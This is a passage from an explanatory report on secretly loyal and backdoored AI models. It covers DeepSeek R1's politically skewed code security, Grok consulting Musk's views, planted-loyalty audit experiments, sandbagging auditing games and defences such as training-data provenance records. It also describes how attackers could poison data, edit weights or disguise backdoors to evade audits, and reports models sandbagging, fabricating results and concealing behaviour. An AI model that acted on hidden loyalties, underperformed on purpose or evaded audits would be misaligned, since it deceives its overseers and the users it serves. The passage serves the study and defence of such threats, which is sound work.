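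There is good evidence for the first step, though. In an evaluation by the American standards agency, NIST (2025), DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a study in which researchers ran R1 locally and found censorship in its weights. The refusals also show that political names can change R1's behaviour on a programming task, but a refusal is a much more direct result of political training than a security flaw would be.

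A general loss of quality could explain the insecure code without a political cause. Irrelevant details in a prompt can distract a model, and R1 may have been trained on worse code from some places. The Washington Post's account raises the second possibility and adds that somebody might have tampered with that code. The invalid PHP and the higher rate for industrial control systems both fit a general loss of quality. However, gersonkroiz found that R1 solved ordinary programming problems normally with the political cues present. That experiment tested only whether the code worked, and working code can still be insecure.

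CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It had largely the same biases, often in a more extreme form. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but CrowdStrike gave no figures for the smaller model. The result also weakens the idea that the bias depends on DeepSeek's pretraining text, because Llama had different pretraining, though R1's answers could still have passed on habits learned from DeepSeek's text. The result doesn't show whether anyone intended the bias. The smaller model may also be easier to distract, which would explain the more extreme results without any hidden message in R1's answers.

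### Similar tests of later models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code*, a 2026 study by an American consulting firm, compared four Chinese models with one American model. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more vulnerabilities for this user than for a neutral one, and DeepSeek V4-Pro had a smaller increase. The American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote more secure code for the government user. But a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score, so a model from a Chinese developer does not necessarily write less secure code. Booz Allen said its evidence did not show backdoors or deliberate intent.

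These results make chance alone a less convincing explanation for the whole group of models. They also make R1's case harder to interpret, because R1 gave Americans its safest code. Anyone proposing a single policy of sabotaging American users would have to explain why it left out R1 and Kimi.

In October 2026, the company Hirundo tried to isolate the cause in a small version of Qwen3-Coder. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how the team asked the model thousands of times for the same web service, which stored users' secrets, and changed only the customer named in the request. The team then ran the services and attacked them, a stricter check than asking another model to read the code.

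The service was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defence contractor than when it was a Chinese one. Services written for a democracy group in Hong Kong exposed users' secrets to other users 28% more often. Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove its political alignment, and the gaps disappeared. On ten other programming tasks, the altered model built working services as often as before.

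This is the best support so far for a link between political training and insecure code, but it concerns a different model from R1. Each main customer had 190 services. If half of the Chinese contractor's services were hackable, a 19% relative rise would be 9.5 percentage points, slightly less than twice the standard error. A gap of that size could easily shrink by chance in a second run. Hirundo could better rule out chance by altering the weights in an unrelated way and checking that the gaps remain. Hirundo also sells the treatment, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

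Even a clean result would not show whether the insecure code was intentional. Removing the political training might also remove a planted link between names and insecure code, so the gap could disappear under either explanation.

### Evidence that would decide between them

DeepSeek has released R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot trace the behaviour to particular examples, and they do not know who supplied the relevant data or why. They can still run experiments that separate some of the explanations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature linked to Chinese government positions in a DeepSeek-R1 model and measured how it affected answers to 30 political questions. Researchers could turn the same feature down when a coding prompt mentions Tibet and check whether the code becomes more secure.

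The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Deliberate training | Side effect of political training | General loss of quality | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, with contexts and analysis fixed beforehand | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap disappears |
| Obscure but harmless places and groups as controls | No gap for controls | Little or no gap for controls | Similar gap for controls | No consistent gap |
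| Political feature turned down | Gap may remain | Gap shrinks | Gap remains | No consistent change |
| Search of the training records | Insecure code paired with sensitive names | Political examples without insecure code | Poor code connected with certain places | No relevant pattern |

The first two tests need only the published weights and enough computing time, and much of the testing would be unnecessary if CrowdStrike released its results for all 121 contexts. Only the training records are likely to show whether the insecure code was planned or a side effect. The most useful records would be the fine-tuning examples that mention the sensitive groups, the rules for rewarding answers, and any instructions to the people who wrote or rated them. According to CrowdStrike, Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so some of this information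 may already exist in an official form.

Finding insecure code paired with sensitive names in the training data would still not prove intent, since DeepSeek could have collected it unaltered from public projects. An investigator would have to find out whether somebody had written or selected it for its flaws.

### Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions

A second deployed model appeared loyal to a person. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025, *Grok*) asked the model to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". For another user, it had searched for Grok's own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

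Grok readily repeated its system prompt, and Willison found no instruction in it to consult Musk. When he asked whom one should support, rather than whom Grok supported, Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. Willison's best guess was that consulting Musk was unintended. When asked for its own opinion, the model had apparently connected its identity with xAI and xAI with its owner.

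xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to rely on their stated beliefs. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company also said that this was not the policy it wanted and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

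The evidence here is better than in R1's case in one respect, because the searches were visible and a small change of wording altered them as the innocent explanation predicts. Grok's own account was less helpful. eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that Grok denied having instructions to consult Musk. The denial was consistent with the published prompt but could not show what Grok had learned in training.

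xAI has an obvious interest in an innocent explanation, and a new line in a prompt can suppress a habit without revealing where it came from. An outsider who wanted to check the company's account would need the training examples and reward rules for questions about the model's own opinions.

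## Planted loyalties under audit, and what a discovered loyalty proves

Outsiders found suspicious behaviour in R1 and Grok without knowing whether anyone had planted it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) instead planted a secret loyalty in a set of models and measured how much an auditor had to know to find it.

The models were versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help one particular politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards political violence. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. All three versions showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met these conditions. They showed it in at most 1% of conversations when the user wanted to help a different politician, and in at most 2.5% when the user had no extreme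 plans.

### Five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by questioning alone, using five techniques. They asked each model directly about its loyalties, began a confession for it to finish in its answer, did the same in a supposedly private notepad, removed the usual chat format, and let it write the user's messages as well as its own. At each level, their questions used only what an auditor at that level would know. The table shows how often each technique revealed the loyalty, with each figure based on 150 answers.

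| Level | What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus which politician it serves | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both the politician and what activates it | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

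Knowing whom the loyalty served helped the auditor a little, but knowing only what activated it did not. Even at level 5, where the auditor already knew everything about the loyalty, most answers revealed nothing about it.

These figures count only answers that a person had checked. An AI judge screened the answers first, and human review confirmed only 71 of the 106 it flagged. Models under pressure to confess often invent a hidden objective, so an investigator cannot accept a confession without checking it.

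The researchers also used Petri, the automated auditing tool, for 20 conversations with each model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, the loyal models scored almost the same as ordinary copies of Qwen. At level 5, the loyal models showed the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations, but the smallest ordinary copy also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations. That copy may have gone along with any extreme request. An investigator who had no ordinary copy for comparison could wrongly conclude that an innocent model had a planted loyalty.

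An auditor who doesn't know the beneficiary could test one candidate after another. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 essay, puts the number of high-priority candidates at about 25, mostly senior officials and company leaders, and at 500 to 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to training at the leading companies. With ten possible activating conditions and 20 Petri conversations for each combination, the short list would take

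25 × 10 × 20 = 5,000 conversations

and the longest one 400,000. The short list is affordable for a large developer, but an attacker could choose somebody who isn't on it.

The complaint about the purchasing assistant already names the beneficiary, so the investigator could begin at level 4 and put rival companies' names into the same questions. Lamerton and Roger made a similar comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model, using four other politicians. At level 5, their five questioning techniques detected the loyalty in 18% of answers for the right politician and 4% to 8% for the others. At level 4, Petri found no meaningful difference between the right politician and the others, so the investigator would also need to work out when the assistant favours the storage company.

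### Checking the training data instead

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger trained three more copies of the 7-billion-parameter model on roughly the same amount of poisoned data, mixed with increasing amounts of ordinary conversation. They then had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random transcripts from each mix on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning they were.

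| Share of data poisoned | Loyalty shown when conditions were met | Transcripts rated 5 | Poisoned ones among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The counts are too small for the exact percentages to mean much. Still, a reviewer would have needed to read only three transcripts from the most diluted mix to find a poisoned one, while the questioning techniques never exposed these diluted models in more than 0.7% of answers at level 4.

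Lamerton and Roger did not report the monitor's recall, but it can be estimated. A random sample of 100 transcripts from each of the three mixes should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones respectively, so the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned transcripts. That is enough to start an investigation, but removing the transcripts it flagged would probably leave at least half of the poisoned ones in the data.

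A sample of 100 also works only when poison is fairly common. If 0.1% of the transcripts were poisoned, the chance that the sample contained none would be

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

The poison in this experiment was also blatant. A transcript in which an assistant helps plan violence for one politician would be hard to explain innocently. An investigator who found it would have both the responsible data and evidence of intent, but wouldn't know who added it. Phantom Transfer's answers look harmless, so a monitor would find no such transcript.

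### Auditors who did not know the answer

Lamerton and Roger knew what they had planted, but in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind test, or auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in training and to hide this, then gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The fourth could only chat with the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

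According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, the auditors identified the goal after finding the training data that had implanted it. The successful teams also had the model's weights, so the game cannot show how they would have done with the data alone. The hidden goal also affected many ordinary answers, so the auditors had more to notice than they would have had with a loyalty that appears only when the model is talking to violent supporters of one politician.

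AI agents have since attempted the same audit. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden goal 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and combining findings from many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent without access to the training data questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that examined the models' internals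 did less well. One of these, meant to make models more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they did not have.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, it averaged 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool did much better than ordinary chat. A good score on one set of test models therefore does not show that a developer's auditors would catch a real attacker.

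All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so this test provides little evidence about false accusations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models. In this game, which involved the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and three had harmless quirks, such as frequent double negatives. The auditors spent 160 person-hours and could examine the models' internal activity, but they missed one sandbagger and flagged all three innocent models. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they had classified two of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing.

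The models without planted loyalties misled the auditors because they were odd, and a company's ordinary models may be odd too. A strange preference found in an audit is a real property of the model, but it may have nothing to do with an attack.

### Origin and content

The essay on secret loyalties distinguishes a motive's content from its origin, which people often confuse. The content is what the model wants, such as to serve a certain person. The origin is how the model came to want it, whether through an attacker or through training that went wrong. Any content can have either origin, as these examples adapted from the essay show.

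| | Loyalty to somebody | Another motive |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | An employee alters training data so that the model serves that employee | An extremist poisons web text to spread an ideology |
| Accidental | A badly designed reward makes a model loyal to the company's chief executive | A model develops a drive to preserve itself |

Auditors look for content. Marks and colleagues' model belongs in the top right of the table and the politician's models in the top left, but the auditors knew the type of origin in advance because they were taking part in an experiment. An investigator who finds a loyalty in a deployed model still has to work out which row it belongs in.

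Calling a model secretly loyal can presuppose that someone intended the loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody intentionally caused, so under that definition nobody could use the term without first proving intent. The abstract of the related conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, leaves intent out of its definition and requires only that the model advances someone's interests without disclosing it.

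A model could plausibly become loyal to someone by accident. It has information about who made it, so "serve my maker" is a simple goal for it to learn. Serving the chief executive might happen to earn good scores in training. Human writing also contains many characters loyal to their creators, which a model could learn from. Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions may be a mild example of accidental loyalty.

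### Cover for a planted loyalty

The essay argues that accidental loyalties provide cover for planted ones if they are common, and that a loyalty is weaker evidence of planting the more prominent its beneficiary is in the training data. Bayes' rule supports both claims, with a qualification.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in 1,000 has a planted loyalty to its developer's chief executive, and one in 100 has picked up such a loyalty by accident. If an auditor finds a loyalty to the chief executive, the odds that somebody planted it are 1 to 10, or about 9%. Now suppose that one model in 10,000 has a planted loyalty to a junior engineer whom hardly anyone has written about, and one in 100,000 has an accidental one. If the auditor finds a loyalty to the engineer, the odds that somebody planted it are 10 to 1, or about 91%. A loyalty to the engineer is therefore much stronger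 evidence of sabotage, even though fewer models have a planted loyalty to the engineer than to the chief executive.

However, prominent people are also more attractive beneficiaries of a planted loyalty. If planted loyalties to chief executives were as common as accidental ones, the probability that a discovered one was planted would be 50%. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, points out that senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as business and influence internal reviews. The chief executive may therefore have the best opportunity to plant a loyalty and also be the beneficiary for whom it looks most innocent.

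Nobody knows the real rates. Auditors could estimate the accidental rate by looking for the same loyalty in many models they have good reason to trust. They could also compare models from different developers. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a single attacker is unlikely to reach every leading company, so planted loyalties should differ between companies' models. If models from several companies all favour the same storage provider, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as enthusiastic web text, than an employee at one of them. But the web text could itself be poisoned, or one company's model could have passed the preference to the others through distillation.

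### Concealment that nobody planned

The essay treats a loyalty that seems optimised for sneakiness as more incriminating. Some experimental evidence supports this. The *AuditBench* models often disclosed their hidden behaviours until the researchers trained them not to, so having a hidden behaviour did not automatically lead a model to conceal it.

Behaviour that looks like concealment can have an innocent cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on working out why a model misbehaved, lists ten alarming cases for which researchers later found harmless explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after the real ones included fake, defamatory material about Anthropic. This looked like deception to protect the company, but Anthropic concluded that the model had taken the material for an attack, which it had been trained to ignore. In another, DeepSeek-R1 deliberately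 scored badly on a maths test, apparently because it took a document about the consequences of high scores as an instruction to do badly.

Those explanations concern the model's motive. A model could also knowingly hide something even if nobody intended it to, because ordinary training might reward concealment. A developer who penalises alarming answers may teach a model to stop admitting a preference it still has. Taylor and colleagues warn that training a model not to refuse requests could accidentally remove only the open refusals and leave it quietly underperforming. In the experiments on conditional misalignment, later training on good data similarly hid bad behaviour from standard tests.

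Developers correct the loyalties that their tests reveal, so any loyalty that remains in a released model will tend to be one the tests missed. It will therefore probably look well hidden to an outside auditor, whether it was planted or accidental.

Concealment is stronger evidence of a planted loyalty when it matches something that only an insider knew. Suppose the purchasing assistant gives fair advice on the exact questions in its developer's private test, but favours the storage company when an investigator rewords them. Training could produce this by accident only if the test questions had leaked into the training data, which the investigator can check. Some alterations to a model's weights, such as a cryptographic backdoor, would also be very hard to explain by ordinary training.

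An employee might claim that they built a loyal model for research and that its transcripts leaked into the training data. According to the essay, this story would probably not survive scrutiny. It has some plausibility, because Lamerton and Roger did build loyal models for research, but a real project should have a plan, colleagues who knew about it and a record of the transcripts' storage.

### The beneficiary and the culprit

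A discovered loyalty doesn't prove that the person the model serves planted it, because an attacker can choose somebody else as the beneficiary. An admirer could plant a loyalty to a politician who knows nothing about it, and a rival could plant one to cause a scandal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* comes close to treating the beneficiary as the prime suspect when it describes every secret loyalty as paired with an attacker, whom investigators need to catch only once.

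The politician in Lamerton and Roger's experiment had no part in it. If a deployed model urged violence on a politician's behalf, as theirs did, the discovery would probably do the politician more harm than good, so an investigator would also have to consider the politician's enemies. Similarly, a competitor of the storage company could plant a clumsy preference for that company and wait for customers to complain.

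An attacker who expects to benefit from a planted loyalty wants it to stay hidden, while one who wants to frame the beneficiary needs an auditor to find it. A loyalty that is easy to find is therefore weaker evidence that the beneficiary planted it, though an incompetent attacker or an accident could also have produced it.

The audit may not identify the intended beneficiary. A less selective version of Lamerton and Roger's 7-billion-parameter model also showed the behaviour for other politicians in 19% of conversations, mostly for those whose politics resembled the intended one's. The researchers think the true figure may be nearer 13%, because their AI judge tended to over-report. An investigator who tested one of these other politicians first might have stopped there and named the wrong beneficiary.

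Such errors are a problem for attackers too. The essay notes that it may be hard to reliably give a model the one specific goal an attacker needs. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* finds little evidence of this difficulty, citing Lamerton and Roger's models, which it says behaved as intended. They did so in conversations similar to their training, but in Petri's less familiar conversations, the three diluted models showed the loyalty in only three of 60 attempts at level 5. A planted loyalty that appears so erratically could easily be mistaken for an accident.

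### Boundaries, traces and deterrence

To find the culprit, an investigator has to look beyond the model for traces that an attacker may leave at the boundaries of the training process. According to the essay, developers can also guard these boundaries, for instance by requiring several people to approve a change.

Some of these boundaries are open to the public. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code collections that DeepSeek used to train R1, and how this text later let users get around the model's safety rules. He needed no access to the company. Outsiders might also influence a model through the ratings that users give its answers. Outsiders lack control, however, because their text may be filtered out or fail to have the intended effect. Insiders can be more precise, but they are more likely to appear in a log.

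*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that attackers will probably ask an AI research assistant to do the technical work, so a developer could also look for evidence in the assistant's chat logs. A message asking for a hidden loyalty would be close to proof of intent. But an attacker could prepare the poisoned data on an outside computer, using a model whose conversations the developer cannot see.

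Unlike an accident, an attacker can also be afraid of punishment. The essay argues that people will not attempt an attack if the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit. For a penalty that depends on proving intent, the condition is

chance of discovery × chance of tracing the culprit × chance of proving intent × penalty > benefit

where each chance assumes that the previous step has succeeded. If the chances are 50%, 50% and 20%, the attacker faces the penalty 5% of the time, so it has to be more than 20 times the benefit. An attacker who makes the loyalty look accidental, and so cuts the last chance to 2%, raises that to 200 times. The disguise weakens deterrence even if auditors always find the loyalty.

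A developer could impose some penalties, such as ending a supplier's contract, without proving intent. This would encourage suppliers to be careful, but it would also punish honest mistakes and reward anyone who framed a competitor. In the essay's judgement, if a model's loyalty to an employee looks like one of its usual quirks, that would justify investigating the model further but not the employee.

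It is uncertain how much the law would help. Banerjee and Aarne think the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. They think other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they know of no court that has tested that law on employees who corrupt a model through authorized access. Even the Economic Espionage Act requires proof of intent, which is why the former Google engineer's espionage convictions did not stand.

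Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States have less to fear from courts than from diplomatic consequences and retaliation, both of which depend on a convincing attribution. Banerjee and Aarne think criminals who want money have easier ways to get it, but that may not be true of a storage company, which would profit directly from every biased recommendation. The essay suggests that many attackers might accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of controlling a superintelligent AI. The threat of prison is unlikely to deter someone who would accept that risk.

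## Recording training data and testing auditors against attackers: a defence proposal

The threat of punishment may not stop the most determined attackers, so developers also have to make poisoning harder to carry out and easier to trace. Tom Davidson proposes a research programme for this in what he calls a rough note, published by Forethought in January 2026. He worries most about a future model that secretly serves one person, takes over the work of AI research and passes that loyalty on to its successors. But the records and tests he proposes would also help investigate a biased purchasing assistant.

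Davidson thinks such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. He wants the work to start earlier because some defences take a long time to build. If developers can defend against the attacks only by recording all their training data, they will have to set up the recording well before they need it. Investigators would also need those records, since it may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards where the data came from.

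### Plans A, B and C

The note describes three levels of security, which differ in what the developer has secured.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against swapping the deployed model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audits of the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

Davidson suspected that leading AI companies were at Plan C, but gave no evidence. Under Plan C, an attacker doesn't need to poison anything. It would probably be easier to prepare a separate loyal model and substitute it for the one that passed the audit. An investigator who then searched the official training data would find nothing wrong and might blame an accident.

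A simple comparison of hashes can rule this out. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of the model in use with that of the approved version. The check is harder during training because the weights change constantly, but the weights at the end of one stage should still match those at the start of the next.

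Hashes also cover attacks that a record of training data would miss. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could plant a hidden behaviour in an AI agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the basic units of the network. Such an edit between two stages would make the hashes differ. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can spot the resulting unusual weights.

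Davidson expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run but would still give it about 55% of new research effort, with 40% for Plan A and 5% for Plan C. Companies would probably be at Plan B if superhuman AI arrived within a few years, so research on it is urgent. Plan C gets little because better audits cannot help if an attacker can replace the model after the audit.

In January, Davidson also thought that questioning a model would probably still reveal a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger have since shown that questioning can miss a narrow loyalty almost completely, but that reading a small sample of the training data exposed it. This strengthens the case for Plan A, at least against poisoned data as blatant as theirs.

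### An exercise for attackers and defenders

Davidson proposes an exercise to find out which defences are good enough. One team tries to poison a model, and another tries to detect or remove the poison. The attackers win if their model avoids detection and then misbehaves in use.

The defenders first set up the best available data filters and audits, then leave them unchanged. The attackers might start with a password that removes the model's safety limits, since Davidson considers this the easiest attack. If the attackers fail, the organisers give them more power, which may include adding large amounts of data at any point in training, testing their poison repeatedly against the defenders' methods, or examining the model's internals halfway through training.

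Once an attack succeeds, the attackers have to keep it unchanged while the defenders look for a way to counter it. If the defenders find one that works reliably, the attackers try again. If they can't, the organisers give them more advantages, for example by keeping the defenders' methods secret from the attackers. The organisers can then see which extra measure allowed the defenders to counter the attack and whether its benefit justifies its drawbacks.

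Under Plan B, the defenders lack the data record, so the organisers might give them more computing power or tell them whom the model secretly serves. Davidson also suggests that the defenders plant several passwords of their own and train the model to ignore them, in the hope that it will ignore the attackers' password too. It is unclear whether this would work. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering their activations. When they did not know the trigger, their method worked no better than steering in random directions.

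Banerjee and Aarne propose similar exercises, funded by the US government, in which the attackers start with full access and lose some of it in each round. This would show the minimum security that defenders need. The attackers would work on a replica of the training system, because poisoning a real training run could ruin a model worth millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test pretraining poison, since later training might remove it.

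As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from a full exercise of either kind. Auditing games have tested parts of the idea, but without repeated rounds in which each side responds to the other.

Davidson's exercise would also have to change to test disguised poisoning. His attackers lose when the defenders detect the problem, but a saboteur who wants to pass for a careless contractor can succeed even if they detect it. The organisers could add models with accidental faults and let the attackers win whenever the defenders mistake sabotage for an accident. They would also have to count false accusations, or the defenders could win by always blaming sabotage.

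Such an exercise could supply likelihood ratios that investigators currently have to guess. Suppose the defenders examined 20 planted faults and 20 accidental ones, and blamed sabotage for 16 of the planted faults and four of the accidental ones. The likelihood ratio for a verdict of sabotage would be

(16 ÷ 20) ÷ (4 ÷ 20) = 4

With the earlier odds of 1 to 50, a verdict of sabotage from defenders who are right in 80% of cases would raise the probability of sabotage to only about 7%. That verdict alone would not justify an accusation.

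### Why staff might not see the whole audit

The attackers' most useful power in the exercise may be the chance to practise. Suppose an audit catches 90% of poisoned models. An attacker who has only one attempt gets past it 10% of the time. An attacker who can privately run the same audit on 20 different versions has a much better chance of finding one that passes:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The true figure would be lower if the versions resembled each other and failed for the same reasons. But the attacker could learn from each failure, which would raise the figure. Davidson therefore suggests that companies might keep some details of their audits and data filters from most staff.

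Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the filters between teams so that no insider understands all of them. They also recommend planting known bad samples to check that the filters still catch them, since an attacker might have weakened a filter instead of evading it. They acknowledge that secrecy slows the work and could lead to worse filters. Secrecy also gives more power to the few people who know the whole system, and one of them could be the attacker.

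### What the record should contain

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the address and collection time of text from the web, and which model wrote any model-generated text. They also want a separate log of every filter and change applied to the data. An investigator could use this log to discover that someone had removed examples, such as the CoinRun levels with coins in other places.

The developer also has to protect the record. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage where people can add entries but not change them, approval by more than one person for changes to a dataset, copies in several locations and regular hash checks. The hashes can show that a file has not changed since it was recorded, but not that the file was harmless or the entry truthful when it was made.

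Developers should record the models they download as well as their data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both cause coding agents to run an attacker's commands. If a developer trains a poisoned checkpoint on clean data, even a complete record of that data would not contain the cause of the resulting misbehaviour.

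### The order of an investigation

With these records, the purchasing investigator could work from the model back to the people who trained it.

| Step | What she could learn | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the data, checkpoints and logs, and check the deployed model's hash | Whether the model in use is the one that the developer approved | Whether training data could be the cause |
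| Compare the model before and after each training stage | Which stage changed it, and roughly how | Which data |
| Retrain without the suspected sources | Whether the behaviour depends on those sources | Which data |
| Examine the provenance record | Who added the data, and when | Whose data |
| Check the explanation given at the time | Whether the explanation was true | Whether anyone meant it |

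She should copy the evidence before anyone tries to repair the model, because a repair could overwrite the weights or delete the suspected files. Someone outside the team that supplied the data should hold the copies. She should also limit who hears about her findings, so that a saboteur on the team cannot adapt to them, as one allegedly did at ByteDance.

She could then ask every saved checkpoint the same purchasing questions. If the bias first appears after the third batch of fine-tuning, that batch is the obvious place to look, but it may not be the only cause. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of a white paper by Kwon and colleagues, warns that an attacker could split the poison between pretraining and later training so that each part looks harmless alone. Ordinary questions could also miss the stage that planted a backdoor.

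### Comparing a model before and after training

The model's internals may reveal what a stage taught it even when its answers do not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text to a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded its activations on the first five tokens of each text and averaged the differences:

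average difference = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

They then looked for the words that best matched this difference. They also added an amplified version of the difference to the model's activations as it wrote, which made its text resemble the fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice promoted high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

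The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and let it ask each model five questions. The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models, while an agent that could only chat managed 39% with 50 questions. The first agent detected a subliminally trained model's preference for cats without asking it any questions. A reader could not have detected this preference in the numbers used to train the model, so saving the earlier checkpoint can be more useful than saving the data.

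However, the method worked because the fine-tuning data in these tests were narrow. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. When Minder and colleagues added one piece of unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples, the trace became much weaker, and when they added equal amounts, the agents generally failed. Real developers usually mix their data, so an attacker may get this protection without doing anything.

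An attacker could also try to hide the trace. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several detection methods on backdoored versions of one small model. The best method translated the change in the weights into words, and a word that revealed the backdoor was among its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. The researchers then disguised the backdoors. Training a model to behave like the original on ordinary text hid the backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs. Certain changes to how the weights were arranged or trained hid it from methods that compare weights. No method resisted both disguises. An investigator could use several methods together, but an attacker might also combine the disguises.

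Petrowitsch and colleagues scored each method by how high it ranked a word they had chosen in advance. They point out that a real auditor would not know which word to look for. But the purchasing investigator would know, because the customers' complaints name the storage company.

The investigator would also need a model without a backdoor for comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger as highly in a control as in a backdoored model, because it detected that the model had learned to recognise the phrase, not that the phrase activated anything. Without this control, she could blame a supplier whose examples merely contained an unusual reference code.

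Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, address this problem by comparing a model's weight changes with those from known types of training. They look for the mixture that fits best:

weight change ≈ a × (typical change from harmful training) + b × (typical change from harmless training)

score = a ÷ (a + b)

If the best fit has a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, the score is 0.25. The score rises with the harmful share of the data, but 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of the data were harmful. Across 760 test models from four families, the score and the harmful share had a rank correlation of at least 0.986, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

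The researchers also trained pairs of models on the same harmful questions, one to comply and the other to refuse. The score ranked a compliant model above a refusing one about 99% of the time, so it measured what the models had learned to do, not just which topics they had seen.

The purchasing investigator could try to adapt this method by training some copies of the assistant to favour the storage company and others to compare companies fairly. Nobody appears to have tested the method on this kind of preference. A high score would suggest that one training stage had taught the assistant to favour the company, but lopsided examples from an honest contractor could produce the same score.

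Other researchers are trying to recover a hidden trait from the data. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in their report that they knew of no technique for detecting Phantom Transfer or subliminal learning. In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda presented a method in *GhostBusters* that identified the planted trait in Phantom Transfer data without labelled examples. They tested it on the attack's poisoned and clean datasets, so a developer that keeps a clean version of each dataset would be better able to use such methods.

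### Retraining without a suspected source

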